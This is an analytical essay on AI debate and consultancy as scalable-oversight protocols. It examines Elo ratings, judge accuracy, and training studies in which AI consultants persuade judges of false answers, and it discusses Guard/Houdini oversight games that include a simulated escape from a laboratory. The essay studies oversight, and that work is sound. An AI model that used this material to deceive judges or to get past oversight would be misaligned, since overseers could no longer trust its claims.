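Arnesen and colleagues report each debater's strength as a win rate against the average debater in their tournament. The initial model, which had only learned to imitate existing debate transcripts, wins 31% of the time. The fully trained model wins 67%. If the average debater has a rating of zero, then

initial model: 400 × log₁₀(0.31 / 0.69) ≈ −139

trained model: 400 × log₁₀(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ +123

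The gap is 262 points, and the formula turns it into a prediction for the direct match:

1 / (1 + 10^(−262 / 400)) ≈ 0.82

The paper reports that the trained model wins 82.5% of the time against the initial one. This agrees with the prediction, which could be anywhere from about 81.2% to 82.6% because the published figures are rounded.

The direct match was one of the results used to calculate the ratings, so their agreement with it shows only that they summarise it well, which is easier than predicting a new match. The debaters were also successive versions of one model, learning from one judge. A single scale of skill is more likely to fit them than a group of consultants with different styles.

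### A rating depends on the pool and the judge

Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating has no meaning on its own. Researchers have to choose a reference point for the scale. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models by having them set puzzles for each other, gives 1,000 points to the model whose name comes first in the alphabet.

A win rate against the average player also depends on which players are included. If the NYU researchers had added enough strong debaters to raise the average by 123 points, the trained model's win rate would have dropped from 67% to 50% without any change in the model. Ratings from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies have players in common, and preferably the same judge and questions too.

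Debaters' ratings depend on who judges the matches. When Khan and colleagues had other models judge the same debates, stronger judges produced a wider spread of ratings. With AI judges, a debater built on Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and one built on GPT-3.5 had −60, a gap that predicts the first would win about 69% of matches against the second. Yet human judges got very similar results with the two debaters, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models probably differ in what persuades them.

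### When one number is not enough

Elo also treats each consultant's skill as a single number. If X usually beats Y, and Y usually beats Z, then X must be expected to beat Z more often than it beats Y. Head-to-head results need not follow this pattern, even under ensembled consultancy, where every match compares two solo scores. For example, three consultants could earn these average confidences on three questions.

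| Consultant | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Consultant X beats consultant Y on two of three questions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches that one side wins 67% of the time. Xu and colleagues warn that turning separate scores into pairwise wins may create new cycles like this one. Averaging each consultant's scores over all the questions avoids the cycle, and here all three average 0.7.

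When a judge reads two texts together, as in double consultancy, cycles can arise within a single question. Xu and colleagues studied GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between chatbot answers. In the four groups of three chatbots that they examined closely, its preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the chatbots were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences did so on more than 20%. The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. When the researchers ranked 20 chatbots by win rate against a fixed opponent, and repeated this with each chatbot as the opponent, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

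In *CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess-playing AI model, one version was rated 1890 from its games against a single engine, Stockfish. Two rival models were rated 2001 and 2021 on the same test. These ratings imply that the version would score about 35% and 32% against the rivals, but in direct matches it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. A lone consultant's win rate likewise comes from one fixed counterpart, the judge, so it may not predict who wins a direct match. *CHSM8* then fits ratings to all its games together, but even these have error intervals that are too narrow, according to the paper. Resampling the matches captures luck in the results but not the error from fitting them all to a single scale.

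Elo assumes that a single rating captures everything about a player that affects who wins, and it is less clear how much violations of this assumption matter in practice. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the assumption on eight collections of match results, from chess and tennis to human votes on chatbots. In all eight, extra information about the players improved the fit by more than chance would explain, which should not happen if a single rating is enough. Even so, Elo and its close relatives often predicted the next result better than systems with several numbers per player, because those systems need more data than is available for most players. Tang and colleagues also warn that Elo can put players in the wrong order when the matchmaking is uneven. Swiss tournaments are uneven by design, so if one is used to rank consultants, it is worth adding a few matches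 between consultants who did not meet.

### A high rating does not reveal how often a consultant deceives

The subtraction that removes agreement bias also removes information an overseer needs about whether the consultants can convince the judge of false answers. Consultants that earn 0.9 and 0.7 for every answer have a match score of 0.6 to 0.4, and so do consultants that earn 0.4 and 0.2. Both consultants in the first pair convince the judge of every false answer they defend, while neither consultant in the second pair ever does. Because the two pairs have identical head-to-head results, no rating based on those results can distinguish the dangerous pair from the harmless one.

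A match also rewards a consultant as much for persuading the judge of a false answer as of a true one. Suppose the judge's confidence in the answer X argues for is 0.9 when that answer is true and 0.7 when it is false, while for Y the figures are 0.9 and 0.3. X wins by an average of 0.8 to 0.6, only because it is more persuasive when arguing for false answers. The result depends on the sum of each consultant's two confidences and ignores the difference between them, which is what the judge's ability to tell true answers from false ones depends on.

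Researchers who have an answer key can rate a debater separately for defending correct answers and for defending incorrect ones, as Khan and colleagues did. If a debater's rating for correct answers is 200 points higher, the Elo formula predicts that the judge will be right in about 76% of debates between two copies of that debater. Consultants could be rated the same way under ensembled or double consultancy, but the ratings would apply to a judge who has heard both sides, not to one who hears a single consultant.

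### Rating the judge as a player

One way to bring the lone judge back in is to give it a rating too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch errors or misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each language model plays both roles and receives a separate rating for each. Only differences between ratings matter here as well, but the Elo formula converts the difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's into the chance that oversight succeeds, which is one half when the ratings are equal.

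Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected each line to be flat for models too weak to play, then rise, then flatten again once further ability stops helping. The slopes matter most, because if the Houdini line rises faster than the Guard line, oversight gets harder as both sides improve.

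The experiments covered four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding flaws in code, and a simulated escape from a laboratory. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while the Houdini rating stayed flat as debaters became more capable. The rating can stay flat even if debaters become more persuasive, because better debaters also defend the truth better and the gains can offset each other. The debate experiment used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, which is not many for estimating a slope.

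The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often a weaker model could successfully oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one and every step must succeed, and chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success. That chance was an estimated 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate scores higher mostly because of its rules, since a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The general ratings of the models in the study also spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend beyond the observed data.

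Engels and colleagues did not include consultancy, but their method applies easily to it. A consultant defending a false answer is the Houdini, and the judge wins by rejecting the answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges rejected 87% of the false answers that GPT-4 defended and 60% of those that human consultants defended. This would put the judges about 330 points above GPT-4 and 70 points above the human consultants, so the humans would be about 260 points better than GPT-4 at defending false answers. The samples were small. Unlike a rating from matches between consultants, these gaps measure how often a lone consultant convinces the judge of a false answer. Calculating them requires knowing which answers were false.

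## Does judge accuracy fall as consultants become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, and more accurate as debaters did. They made the models more persuasive without training them. A later study found a similar but weaker pattern for debaters. The consultancy result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured a consultant's skill by its win rate, and a high win rate limits how accurate the judge can be.

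### Making speakers more persuasive without training

Khan and colleagues improved existing models' arguments while the debate or consultancy was running, mainly by using best-of-N sampling.

1. The speaker writes N versions of its argument.
2. Software checks the quotations in each version against the story and labels them verified or unverified.
3. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that has not seen the story reads each version next to a dummy reply, which merely asserts that the other answer is right. It gives a probability that the speaker's answer is correct.
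4. The version with the highest probability goes into the transcript, and the judge never sees the others.

In one example, a debater had to argue that the narrator of a story does not regard the character Gorb as a hero. The scoring model gave one version of the argument a probability of 99.98% and another about 95%. Either would probably have persuaded the judge, but best-of-N still selects the first. The scoring model, GPT-4-Turbo, was also the main judge, so the method selects for arguments that work on that judge in particular.

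In the second method, critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several critiques of an argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the speaker rewrites its argument in response. This helped too, but best-of-N helped more for the same number of model calls. With GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from best-of-N levelled off at N = 16. The researchers used a higher sampling temperature for N = 32, which may have made the arguments too varied.

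They built the 20 debaters in their tournament by applying these methods in different amounts to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The choice of model affected a debater's rating more than the amount of these methods did. They made a range of consultants in the same way. In consultancy, a judge also questioned the consultant between rounds.

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the speaker in both protocols.

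| Judge | Accuracy with no arguments | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human accuracy figures for consultancy and debate come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on 47 questions. The 60% accuracy for people who were given no arguments comes from a separate experiment, with 480 verdicts on 24 questions. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 22 points for the model judge and 10 points for people. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose only six points when it heard a consultant, and was 92.5% when it could read the story.

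### Debaters gained more on the correct answer

To see which side benefits from greater skill, Khan and colleagues treated each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the wrong answer. Every debate is then a match between one debater's correct player and another debater's incorrect player. If debater 1 has a correct rating C₁ and debater 2 has an incorrect rating I₂, the expected chance that debater 1 wins when it defends the correct answer is

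P = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁) / 400))

A debater's correct-answer advantage is the difference between its two ratings, C − I. The formula converts this advantage into an expected judge accuracy when the debater faces a copy of itself.

Debaters generally had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. If that pattern is real, self-play debates between stronger models should produce more accurate verdicts. The researchers tested this prediction on 400 questions and found a strong correlation between a debater's overall rating and the judge's accuracy. This was a proper test because the ratings came from different matches on different questions.

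The transcripts suggest a reason. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker debaters were more likely to invent or repeat quotations. Human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its evidence poorly, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the question and that a better debater would have been more likely to find. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, and a more skilled consultant would presumably hide that evidence at least as well.

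Arnesen and colleagues call the trend for debaters ambiguous among GPT-4-level models, which were the strongest in the tournament and are the most relevant to future models. The trend also became less clear when Khan and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to select the arguments, although they reused the old ratings for that comparison instead of running a new tournament. But accuracy rose with rating for all three judge models they tried, two of which were not used to select the arguments.

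All the speakers were also models trained with RLHF, which tends to encourage honesty. A model without that training might defend wrong answers better, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### Consultants gained more on the wrong answer

In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as N increased, and consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones. Selecting the best of N arguments could then turn up deceptive approaches that the models would not normally use.

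This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The debaters were built on the same kinds of model, with the same honesty training, and they gained more when arguing for the correct answer. Among the 16 versions that a debater wrote in each round, those for wrong answers varied more in persuasiveness, so best-of-N could increase persuasiveness more on the wrong side in debate too.

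A ceiling on the win rate for correct answers would explain the difference better. If a judge already accepts nearly every correct answer that a consultant defends, greater skill can only increase wins for wrong answers. In self-play, a debater's opponent improves along with it, so the correct side's win rate does not reach a ceiling in the same way.

In consultancy, the finding that judge accuracy fell and the finding that consultants gained more on wrong answers than on correct ones are equivalent. Judge accuracy depends only on the gap between c, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and i, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, so accuracy falls exactly when i rises more than c. The second finding therefore adds no independent support to the first. In debate, the correct-answer advantage and the self-play accuracy were separate measurements.

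Concessions may also have contributed. Models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes admitted that it was wrong, even when the prompt told them not to. A judge who reads such an admission will nearly always pick the right answer, which inflates accuracy. Best-of-N tends to discard these admissions because they are unpersuasive, so part of the fall in accuracy could come from fewer concessions rather than better deception. Because of this problem, Khan and colleagues chose their consultant prompts by win rate instead of accuracy. But debaters conceded too, and accuracy in debate rose despite the same filtering, so concessions do not explain why accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two protocols.

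### How much of the decline does the cap explain?

Arnesen and colleagues report that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which caps its accuracy below 60%. With that much agreement, the judge could not have matched its 76% accuracy in debate, whatever the consultants argued.

The cap does not explain why accuracy was 54% instead of 60%. If the judge agreed with these consultants exactly 90% of the time and was right 54% of the time, it accepted 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones, so it could tell them apart only slightly.

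Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how well this judge would have done if it had been less ready to agree. The rates at which it accepts correct and wrong answers determine the distance between the theory's two bell curves. That distance determines what its accuracy would be with a neutral threshold, halfway between the curves, and what it would be if the judge heard a case for each answer separately and chose the answer whose case made the stronger impression. The table shows both accuracies for three win rates that would all count as 90% or more, with the judge's actual accuracy held at 54%.

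| Win rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with a neutral threshold | Accuracy from comparing both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 86% | 59% | 63% |
| 93% | 97% | 89% | 63% | 68% |
| 95% | 99% | 91% | 69% | 76% |

In the first row, the consultants' arguments contain little that would help any judge. In the last row, they contain enough for a judge who compared the two cases to do as well as the judge in debate. Both rows are consistent with a reported accuracy of 54%, so we can't tell from that figure alone how misleading the consultants were. The estimates also depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is least reliable when the judge accepts almost everything.

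A test of longer consultancies also points to the judge's threshold. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds and found that extra rounds made consultants less persuasive on both sides, while judge accuracy rose. They suggest that the judge becomes less deferential as it asks more questions. Longer consultancies also give the judge more information, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of deference. But the consultant model stayed the same while its win rate fell and judge accuracy rose, so a downward slope on a plot of accuracy against win rate need not come from differences in the consultants' skill.

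They also had the judge vote several times on each transcript and took the majority verdict. This improved accuracy by four points in debate but reduced it by up to half a point in consultancy, which they read as further evidence that consultancy gets worse as judges get stronger. Half a point on 400 questions is about two questions, so the reduction means little. But voting cancels out random errors. Since it didn't improve accuracy in consultancy, the judge's errors there were probably consistent, as they would be if the judge tended to agree with the consultant.

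Human judges agreed with consultants much less often than GPT-4-Turbo, which almost always believed the same kind of consultant. The human judges' 78% accuracy is possible only if the consultant's win rate was between 28% and 72%, so they must have rejected the consultant's answer at least 28% of the time. The cap on accuracy affected them far less, but they were still ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

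There is less evidence on whether people also become less accurate as consultants improve. Khan and colleagues gave human judges two weaker speakers, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, and collected 519 verdicts. Judges were less accurate in these debates than in those with GPT-4-Turbo, which supports the trend of accuracy rising as debaters improve. For consultancy, they point to a smaller gap between people's accuracy with correct consultants, c, and their accuracy with incorrect ones, 1 − i. That gap is c + i − 1, or twice the win rate minus one. A smaller gap therefore means that the weaker consultants won less often, but the judges' average accuracy could have risen or fallen.

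The point the researchers added at a 100% win rate affects the slope of the line through the consultancy results. The decline in judge accuracy does not seem to depend on that point, because they drew a line only where the trend was statistically significant.

A GPT-4-Turbo judge that was inclined to agree became less accurate when consultants were selected to persuade it. Its accuracy of 54% was close to guessing, so the cause of the decline would hardly matter to anyone who planned to rely on such a judge. But the result is weak evidence about judges that agree less often. Recchia and colleagues summarise this line of work similarly, saying that judges agree more with stronger consultants and that this makes them less accurate.

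### Debaters and consultants were on different scales

Khan and colleagues plotted debate accuracy against Elo rating and consultancy accuracy against win rate. Win rate limits the judge's accuracy in consultancy, whereas Elo rating does not limit it in self-play debate.

They also plotted debate and consultancy side by side, with win rate on both horizontal axes, using only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N. For debaters, this was the win rate against a fixed opponent, Claude 2.1 with no selection of arguments. The two win rates measure different things, because a debater has to beat another model while a consultant only has to get the judge's confidence above 50%.

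The two win rates also cover different ranges. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an average rating of 141 across the judge models, and the fixed opponent had a rating of zero, which gives an expected win rate of about 69% under the Elo formula. The strongest consultants won over 90% of the time, where the cap is tight. Ten points of win rate therefore represent different amounts of skill in the two plots, so we can learn little from comparing the slopes of the lines.

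The directions of the trends are more robust, because stretching or squeezing a scale cannot turn a rising trend into a falling one as long as the speakers stay in the same order. But the consultants' order might change under head-to-head scoring, since a consultant with a higher win rate when arguing alone can still lose head to head. The judge's probabilities from the original sessions would be enough to compute head-to-head scores and check whether accuracy still falls.

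### A weaker link on other tasks

All of these results come from questions about stories that the judge could not read. Khan and colleagues also tried debate on ordinary question sets, where nothing was hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate usually did worse than asking GPT-4 for the answer directly. Using Claude 2 as a weaker judge of GPT-4 debaters did not help either. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were not capable enough as judges for this kind of test.

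Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested the link between debating skill and judge accuracy more broadly, using nine tasks of three types. In extractive tasks, the speakers can read an article that the judge cannot. In closed tasks, such as mathematics and logic problems, everyone sees the same question. One multimodal task adds images.

The researchers rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. The debates consisted only of opening arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings between different debaters. That is about 51 debates on average for each of the ten possible pairs, and fewer for each type of task. Because these numbers are small, the researchers chose the ratings that made the observed results most probable instead of minimising squared errors. They also used 500 in place of 400 in the Elo formula. A gap of 100 points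 therefore predicts a win rate of 61% in this study and 64% in the earlier one, so the ratings are not comparable point for point.

Every debater did better when it defended the correct answer. On extractive tasks, this advantage was slightly larger for higher-rated debaters, and their judges were more accurate. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, judge accuracy varied little, and the advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge depends less on the debaters when it can see the whole problem. They call the overall effect relatively small and say that the stronger trend on the story questions may not carry over to other tasks.

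Best-of-4 raised the rating of Gemini Pro 1.5 but did not significantly increase judge accuracy. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate, since best-of-N is meant as a stand-in for training that takes less compute. However, in their version of best-of-N, the debater model compared its own arguments with one another, whereas in the earlier experiment a copy of the judge model scored each argument separately.

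An analysis of failed debates suggests why better debaters helped less on closed tasks. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that the judge had got wrong and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use the point. With the hidden stories, most errors came from poorly chosen evidence, which a better debater can fix more easily than a judge's failure to follow a correct argument.

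Elasky and colleagues reached a similar view from code and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Adding a critic improved on consultancy in three of their five pairings of speaker and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but greater skill may well help only when the judge can use what that skill adds.

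Kenton and colleagues used only one consultant model, Gemini Pro 1.5, and rated only debaters, so their results don't show whether judge accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive. They found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but this compares the protocols at a single level of skill.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most later experiments also test consultants at a single level of skill. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI speakers. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, in which the consultant's answer was assigned at random, left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. These results support debate over consultancy with human judges, but they do not show how a more skilled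 consultant would have affected accuracy.

The effect of debate varies between model judges. Carro and colleagues found that in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop just missed statistical significance. A trend measured with one judge may therefore not hold for another, even among recent models.

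*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) varied persuasiveness in a different protocol, where two models called the Validator and the Falsifier try to resolve a disagreement. The researchers applied best-of-N to each model separately, with N of 1, 2 or 4, on difficult science questions. Judge accuracy changed little. In some conditions, the models' helpful behaviour became better calibrated while their misleading behaviour became worse calibrated, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Without any selection, the judge was right on 85 of 126 questions (67%). With so few questions, chance could easily shift accuracy by several points, so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

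A toy experiment with images gives the most direct control over a consultant's strength. The original debate proposal included a game in which a weak image classifier acts as the judge and sees only a few pixels. In a newer version, the judge sees 4 of the 36 squares that make up a picture. The consultant sees the whole picture, claims that it shows a particular thing, and chooses which squares to reveal. It makes whichever claim it can get the judge to believe most strongly, whether or not it is true. To vary the consultant's strength, the experimenters make it choose at random from a larger or smaller share of its best options.

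Stronger consultants chose the wrong label more often when the judge had learned only from randomly chosen squares. The share of correct labels fell by 3 to 23 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest consultant across all six versions of the task. With two opposing agents, it stayed within about four points of its starting level. The consultant picks its own answer in this setup, so accuracy is not capped by assigning it wrong answers half the time. Accuracy fell because the consultant found unusual sets of squares that fooled the judge.

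The judge's own reading of the squares, however, first became more accurate as the consultant got stronger on five of the six versions, because the consultant was choosing more informative squares. Its accuracy fell only when the consultant was close to full strength. A study that covered only part of this range of consultant strength could find either a rising or a falling trend.

The experimenters then trained the judge on squares that the consultant had chosen to persuade it. After this training, consultancy did about as well as debate, even with a strong consultant. In this setting, the harm done by a persuasive consultant depended on whether the judge had been trained on its choices. This may not hold for people or language models reading arguments, who are very different from a small classifier looking at pixels and harder to retrain.

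## Should a trained consultant be scored on the game it was trained to play?

Best-of-N sampling picks the most persuasive of the arguments a model already writes. Training changes what the model writes, so training is a closer test of what happens when developers use a judge's verdicts as a reward. Arnesen and colleagues trained one model as a debater and another as a consultant, with the same judge for both, and measured how accurate the judge was as each model improved. They scored the consultant by its win rate in single consultancy because that was the game it was trained to play. This is a reasonable way to check that the training worked but a poor way to compare the consultant's progress with the debater's, and the researchers already had the data for a better comparison.

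### How the NYU researchers trained their models

Both models began as Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers used a version that could read 262,000 tokens at once, because the stories can exceed 10,000. They first trained each model to imitate existing speeches. The debater's training set had 2,574 speeches, 564 by human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues and the rest by the best GPT-4-Turbo debater in the study by Khan and colleagues. The consultant's training set had 2,530 consultant speeches from the same two studies.

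The researchers next used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. Standard DPO uses only which response is better. Since the judge gave probabilities, the researchers modified DPO to use how much better one speech was than the other. They collected the pairs with a procedure they call branching rollouts. The following example, with invented confidences, shows how it works in a consultancy.

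1. The consultant writes two versions of its first speech, A and B, both for the same answer.
2. It writes two alternative second speeches to follow A and two to follow B, which makes four transcripts.
3. The judge reads each transcript and gives its confidence in the consultant's answer: 0.8 and 0.6 for the transcripts that begin with A, and 0.5 and 0.3 for those that begin with B.
4. Each second speech gets the confidence from its own transcript. Each first speech gets the average over its two transcripts, which is 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B.

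This produces three pairs: A against B, the two speeches that follow A, and the two that follow B. If the speeches in a pair score C₁ and C₂, training pushes the model to prefer the speech that scored C₁ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂)))

The constant γ determines how much a gap in confidence matters. It was 10 for consultancy and 7 for debate. In the example, A beats B by 0.3, so the target is 95%. The gap in each of the other pairs is 0.2, so their target is 88%. Debate training uses the same procedure, except that an opponent also speaks and only one of the two debaters writes alternatives.

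The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence, or the logarithm of its odds, as the reward. These models beat the imitation-only model in 79% and 76% of rounds, respectively, but won only 41% and 42% against a model trained on the plain confidence, so the researchers kept the plain confidence as the reward.

Training ran for two iterations. Each added 7,512 pairs, drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions. The second iteration restarted from the imitation-only model and used all the pairs collected so far. All the checkpoints in the results come from this second iteration. The researchers tested them on 433 hard questions, after removing questions whose stories appeared in the training transcripts.

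### Does the training objective justify the lone win rate?

Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that ensembled and double consultancy would allow head-to-head matches, but they use the single-consultancy win rate "because the models are trained to win at single consultancy". Ensembled and double consultancy were used only for evaluation. The same consultant model gave the speeches in all three forms, and its single-consultancy win rate served as the measure of skill in each.

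There is a good argument for scoring a consultant on the game it was trained to play. A plot of accuracy against skill is informative only if training changes the models' measured skill. The consultant's training did not reward speeches that hold up beside a rival's, so double-consultancy matches might have shown little progress even if the training had worked as intended. The win rate of a consultant arguing alone also stays the same when researchers add or remove checkpoints, whereas a debater's win rate against the average debater changes.

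But the training reward was the judge's confidence, and the win rate depends only on whether that confidence was above 0.5. In the example above, both transcripts that begin with A count as wins, yet training favours the one that scored 0.8. The training targets depend only on the differences between confidences. If the judge lowered every confidence by 0.15, the targets would not change, but the consultant would win one of the four sessions instead of two.

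The score of an ensembled match also depends only on a gap, the difference between the two consultants' average confidences. The consultants swap sides, so the match compares how much confidence each earns when arguing for the same answers, much as the modified DPO does. Match scores averaged over all the questions rank consultants by their mean confidence, which is the reward they trained for. The argument from training therefore counts against double consultancy, but if the experimenter averages the match scores, it supports ensembled matches at least as well as it supports the lone win rate. Counting matches won would discard the margins, much as the 50% cutoff does.

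### A flat line for consultants

Training made the consultant more persuasive. The judge sided with the imitation-only version 36% of the time and with the fully trained version 50%. The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 52%, without explaining the discrepancy. If the consultant argued each side of the 433 questions once, there were 866 sessions per version, and chance could easily produce a two-point difference.

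In consultancy, the judge was no more accurate with the trained consultant than with the imitation-only one, and Arnesen and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between win rate and judge accuracy. In debate, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model than with the imitation-only one (p < 10⁻⁶). The researchers never trained the debater to make the judge accurate, so it must have learned something useful to the judge while learning to win.

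Accuracy in single consultancy averaged 68% across the checkpoints. If it was 68% at both the start and the end of training, we can calculate from the win rates how often the judge accepted right and wrong answers.

| Consultant | Win rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Highest accuracy possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36% | 54% | 18% | 86% |
| Fully trained | 50% | 68% | 32% | 100% |

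On these estimates, training raised the consultant's success rate by 14 points for both right and wrong answers. The two changes cancel out, so the judge's overall accuracy stays the same, but it now accepts nearly twice as many false answers. Someone who uses the judge mainly to catch false answers is therefore worse off after the training.

The cap on accuracy cannot explain the flat line. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the cap tightened as consultants improved, and the judge almost always agreed with the strongest of them. In the NYU experiment it loosened, from 86% to 100%, because the win rate started below one half. The NYU researchers suspect that their judge was sceptical of the early consultant because the judge had been trained on transcripts of people and GPT-4. Because the cap loosened, their result is better evidence about what consultants learn than the earlier decline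 was, though it is evidence of no improvement rather than of harm.

### The two slopes are on different scales

The consultant's win rate rose by 14 points, and the debater's rose by 36, from 31% to 67%. These gains are not directly comparable, because the debater's score is relative to rival checkpoints while the consultant's is absolute.

The difference matters because the consultants may have improved less than the debaters. In debate, accuracy rose 4 points while win rate rose 36. If a point of win rate reflects the same gain in skill in both games, the consultants' 14 points would, at that rate, raise accuracy by only about 1.6 points. With 866 sessions, the standard error of one checkpoint's accuracy is also about 1.6 points. Testing several checkpoints helps, but a rise that small could still look like noise. Accuracy might therefore increase about as steeply with a consultant's skill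 as with a debater's, and the experiment could have missed it.

Head-to-head results would show how much the consultants had improved. The trained debater beats its imitation-only version 82.5% of the time, but the figure for consultants could be almost anything above 50%. Here are two ways the lone win rate could rise from 36% to 50%.

- Training raises the judge's confidence slightly in every session, which is enough to carry 14% of sessions over the 50% line. The trained consultant then beats the imitation-only one on every question.
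- Training turns losses into wins in 14% of sessions, scattered at random among the questions, and has no effect on the rest. The trained consultant then does better on about 26% of questions and ties on the others. Counting a tie as half a win, it scores 63%.

If the trained consultant won 80% or more of its matches, it would have improved about as much as the debater without benefiting the judge. That would be stronger evidence against consultancy than the published plot. If it won about 60%, the flat line would cover only a small range of skill, and the contrast with debate would be less impressive.

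Replotting consultancy accuracy against a different skill score would probably still give a flat line, because the checkpoints come from a single training run and most reasonable scores would put them in roughly the same order. Over a full course of training, accuracy rose by four points in debate and did not rise in consultancy, and this comparison does not require a skill score.

The replot would also have taken little extra work, because the researchers already had the judge's probabilities from ensembled consultancy at every checkpoint. They report no match results for consultants.

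In preliminary experiments, the same NYU researchers came closer to a common scale. They built 16 speakers by running four fine-tuned open models at four best-of-N settings each, and gave every speaker one speech per question. They measured skill with a round-robin debate tournament, and seem to have used the results to measure skill in consultancy too. In debate, accuracy rose with skill, and the trend for double consultancy was almost identical. The trend for single consultancy was flat or slightly positive.

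Debate's advantage over double consultancy disappeared on a shared scale. This result doesn't replace the missing replot, because the tournament measured how well the speakers debated, the speakers were different models from the later checkpoints, and each gave only one speech, with no chance to answer an opponent. Still, it suggests that the difference between debate and consultancy depends on which form of consultancy researchers use, as well as on how they measure skill.

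### Where debate's nine-point lead comes from

Averaged over all checkpoints, debate was nine points more accurate than single consultancy. The other two forms of consultancy each add one feature of debate, so they can be used to estimate how much each feature contributes to this lead. Arnesen and colleagues also split the questions by difficulty. They let the imitation-only debater choose which answer to defend and called a question easy if it chose correctly, which it did 66% of the time.

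| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both cases, by debaters who see each other's first speeches | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

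Hearing a case for each answer adds four points, even when the judge never compares them directly. This helps when one answer has much stronger evidence than the other. Reading the cases side by side adds three more points. Only the last two points come from having an opponent, during training or in the debate.

Those last two points come almost entirely from the hard questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. That is encouraging for debate, since oversight matters most on questions that the models find difficult. However, there were only about 147 hard questions, and the model that sorted them had learned to defend answers it was given, which is a different skill from finding the right one. The link between debating skill and judge accuracy was statistically significant on both easy and hard questions, while none of the links for consultants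 were.

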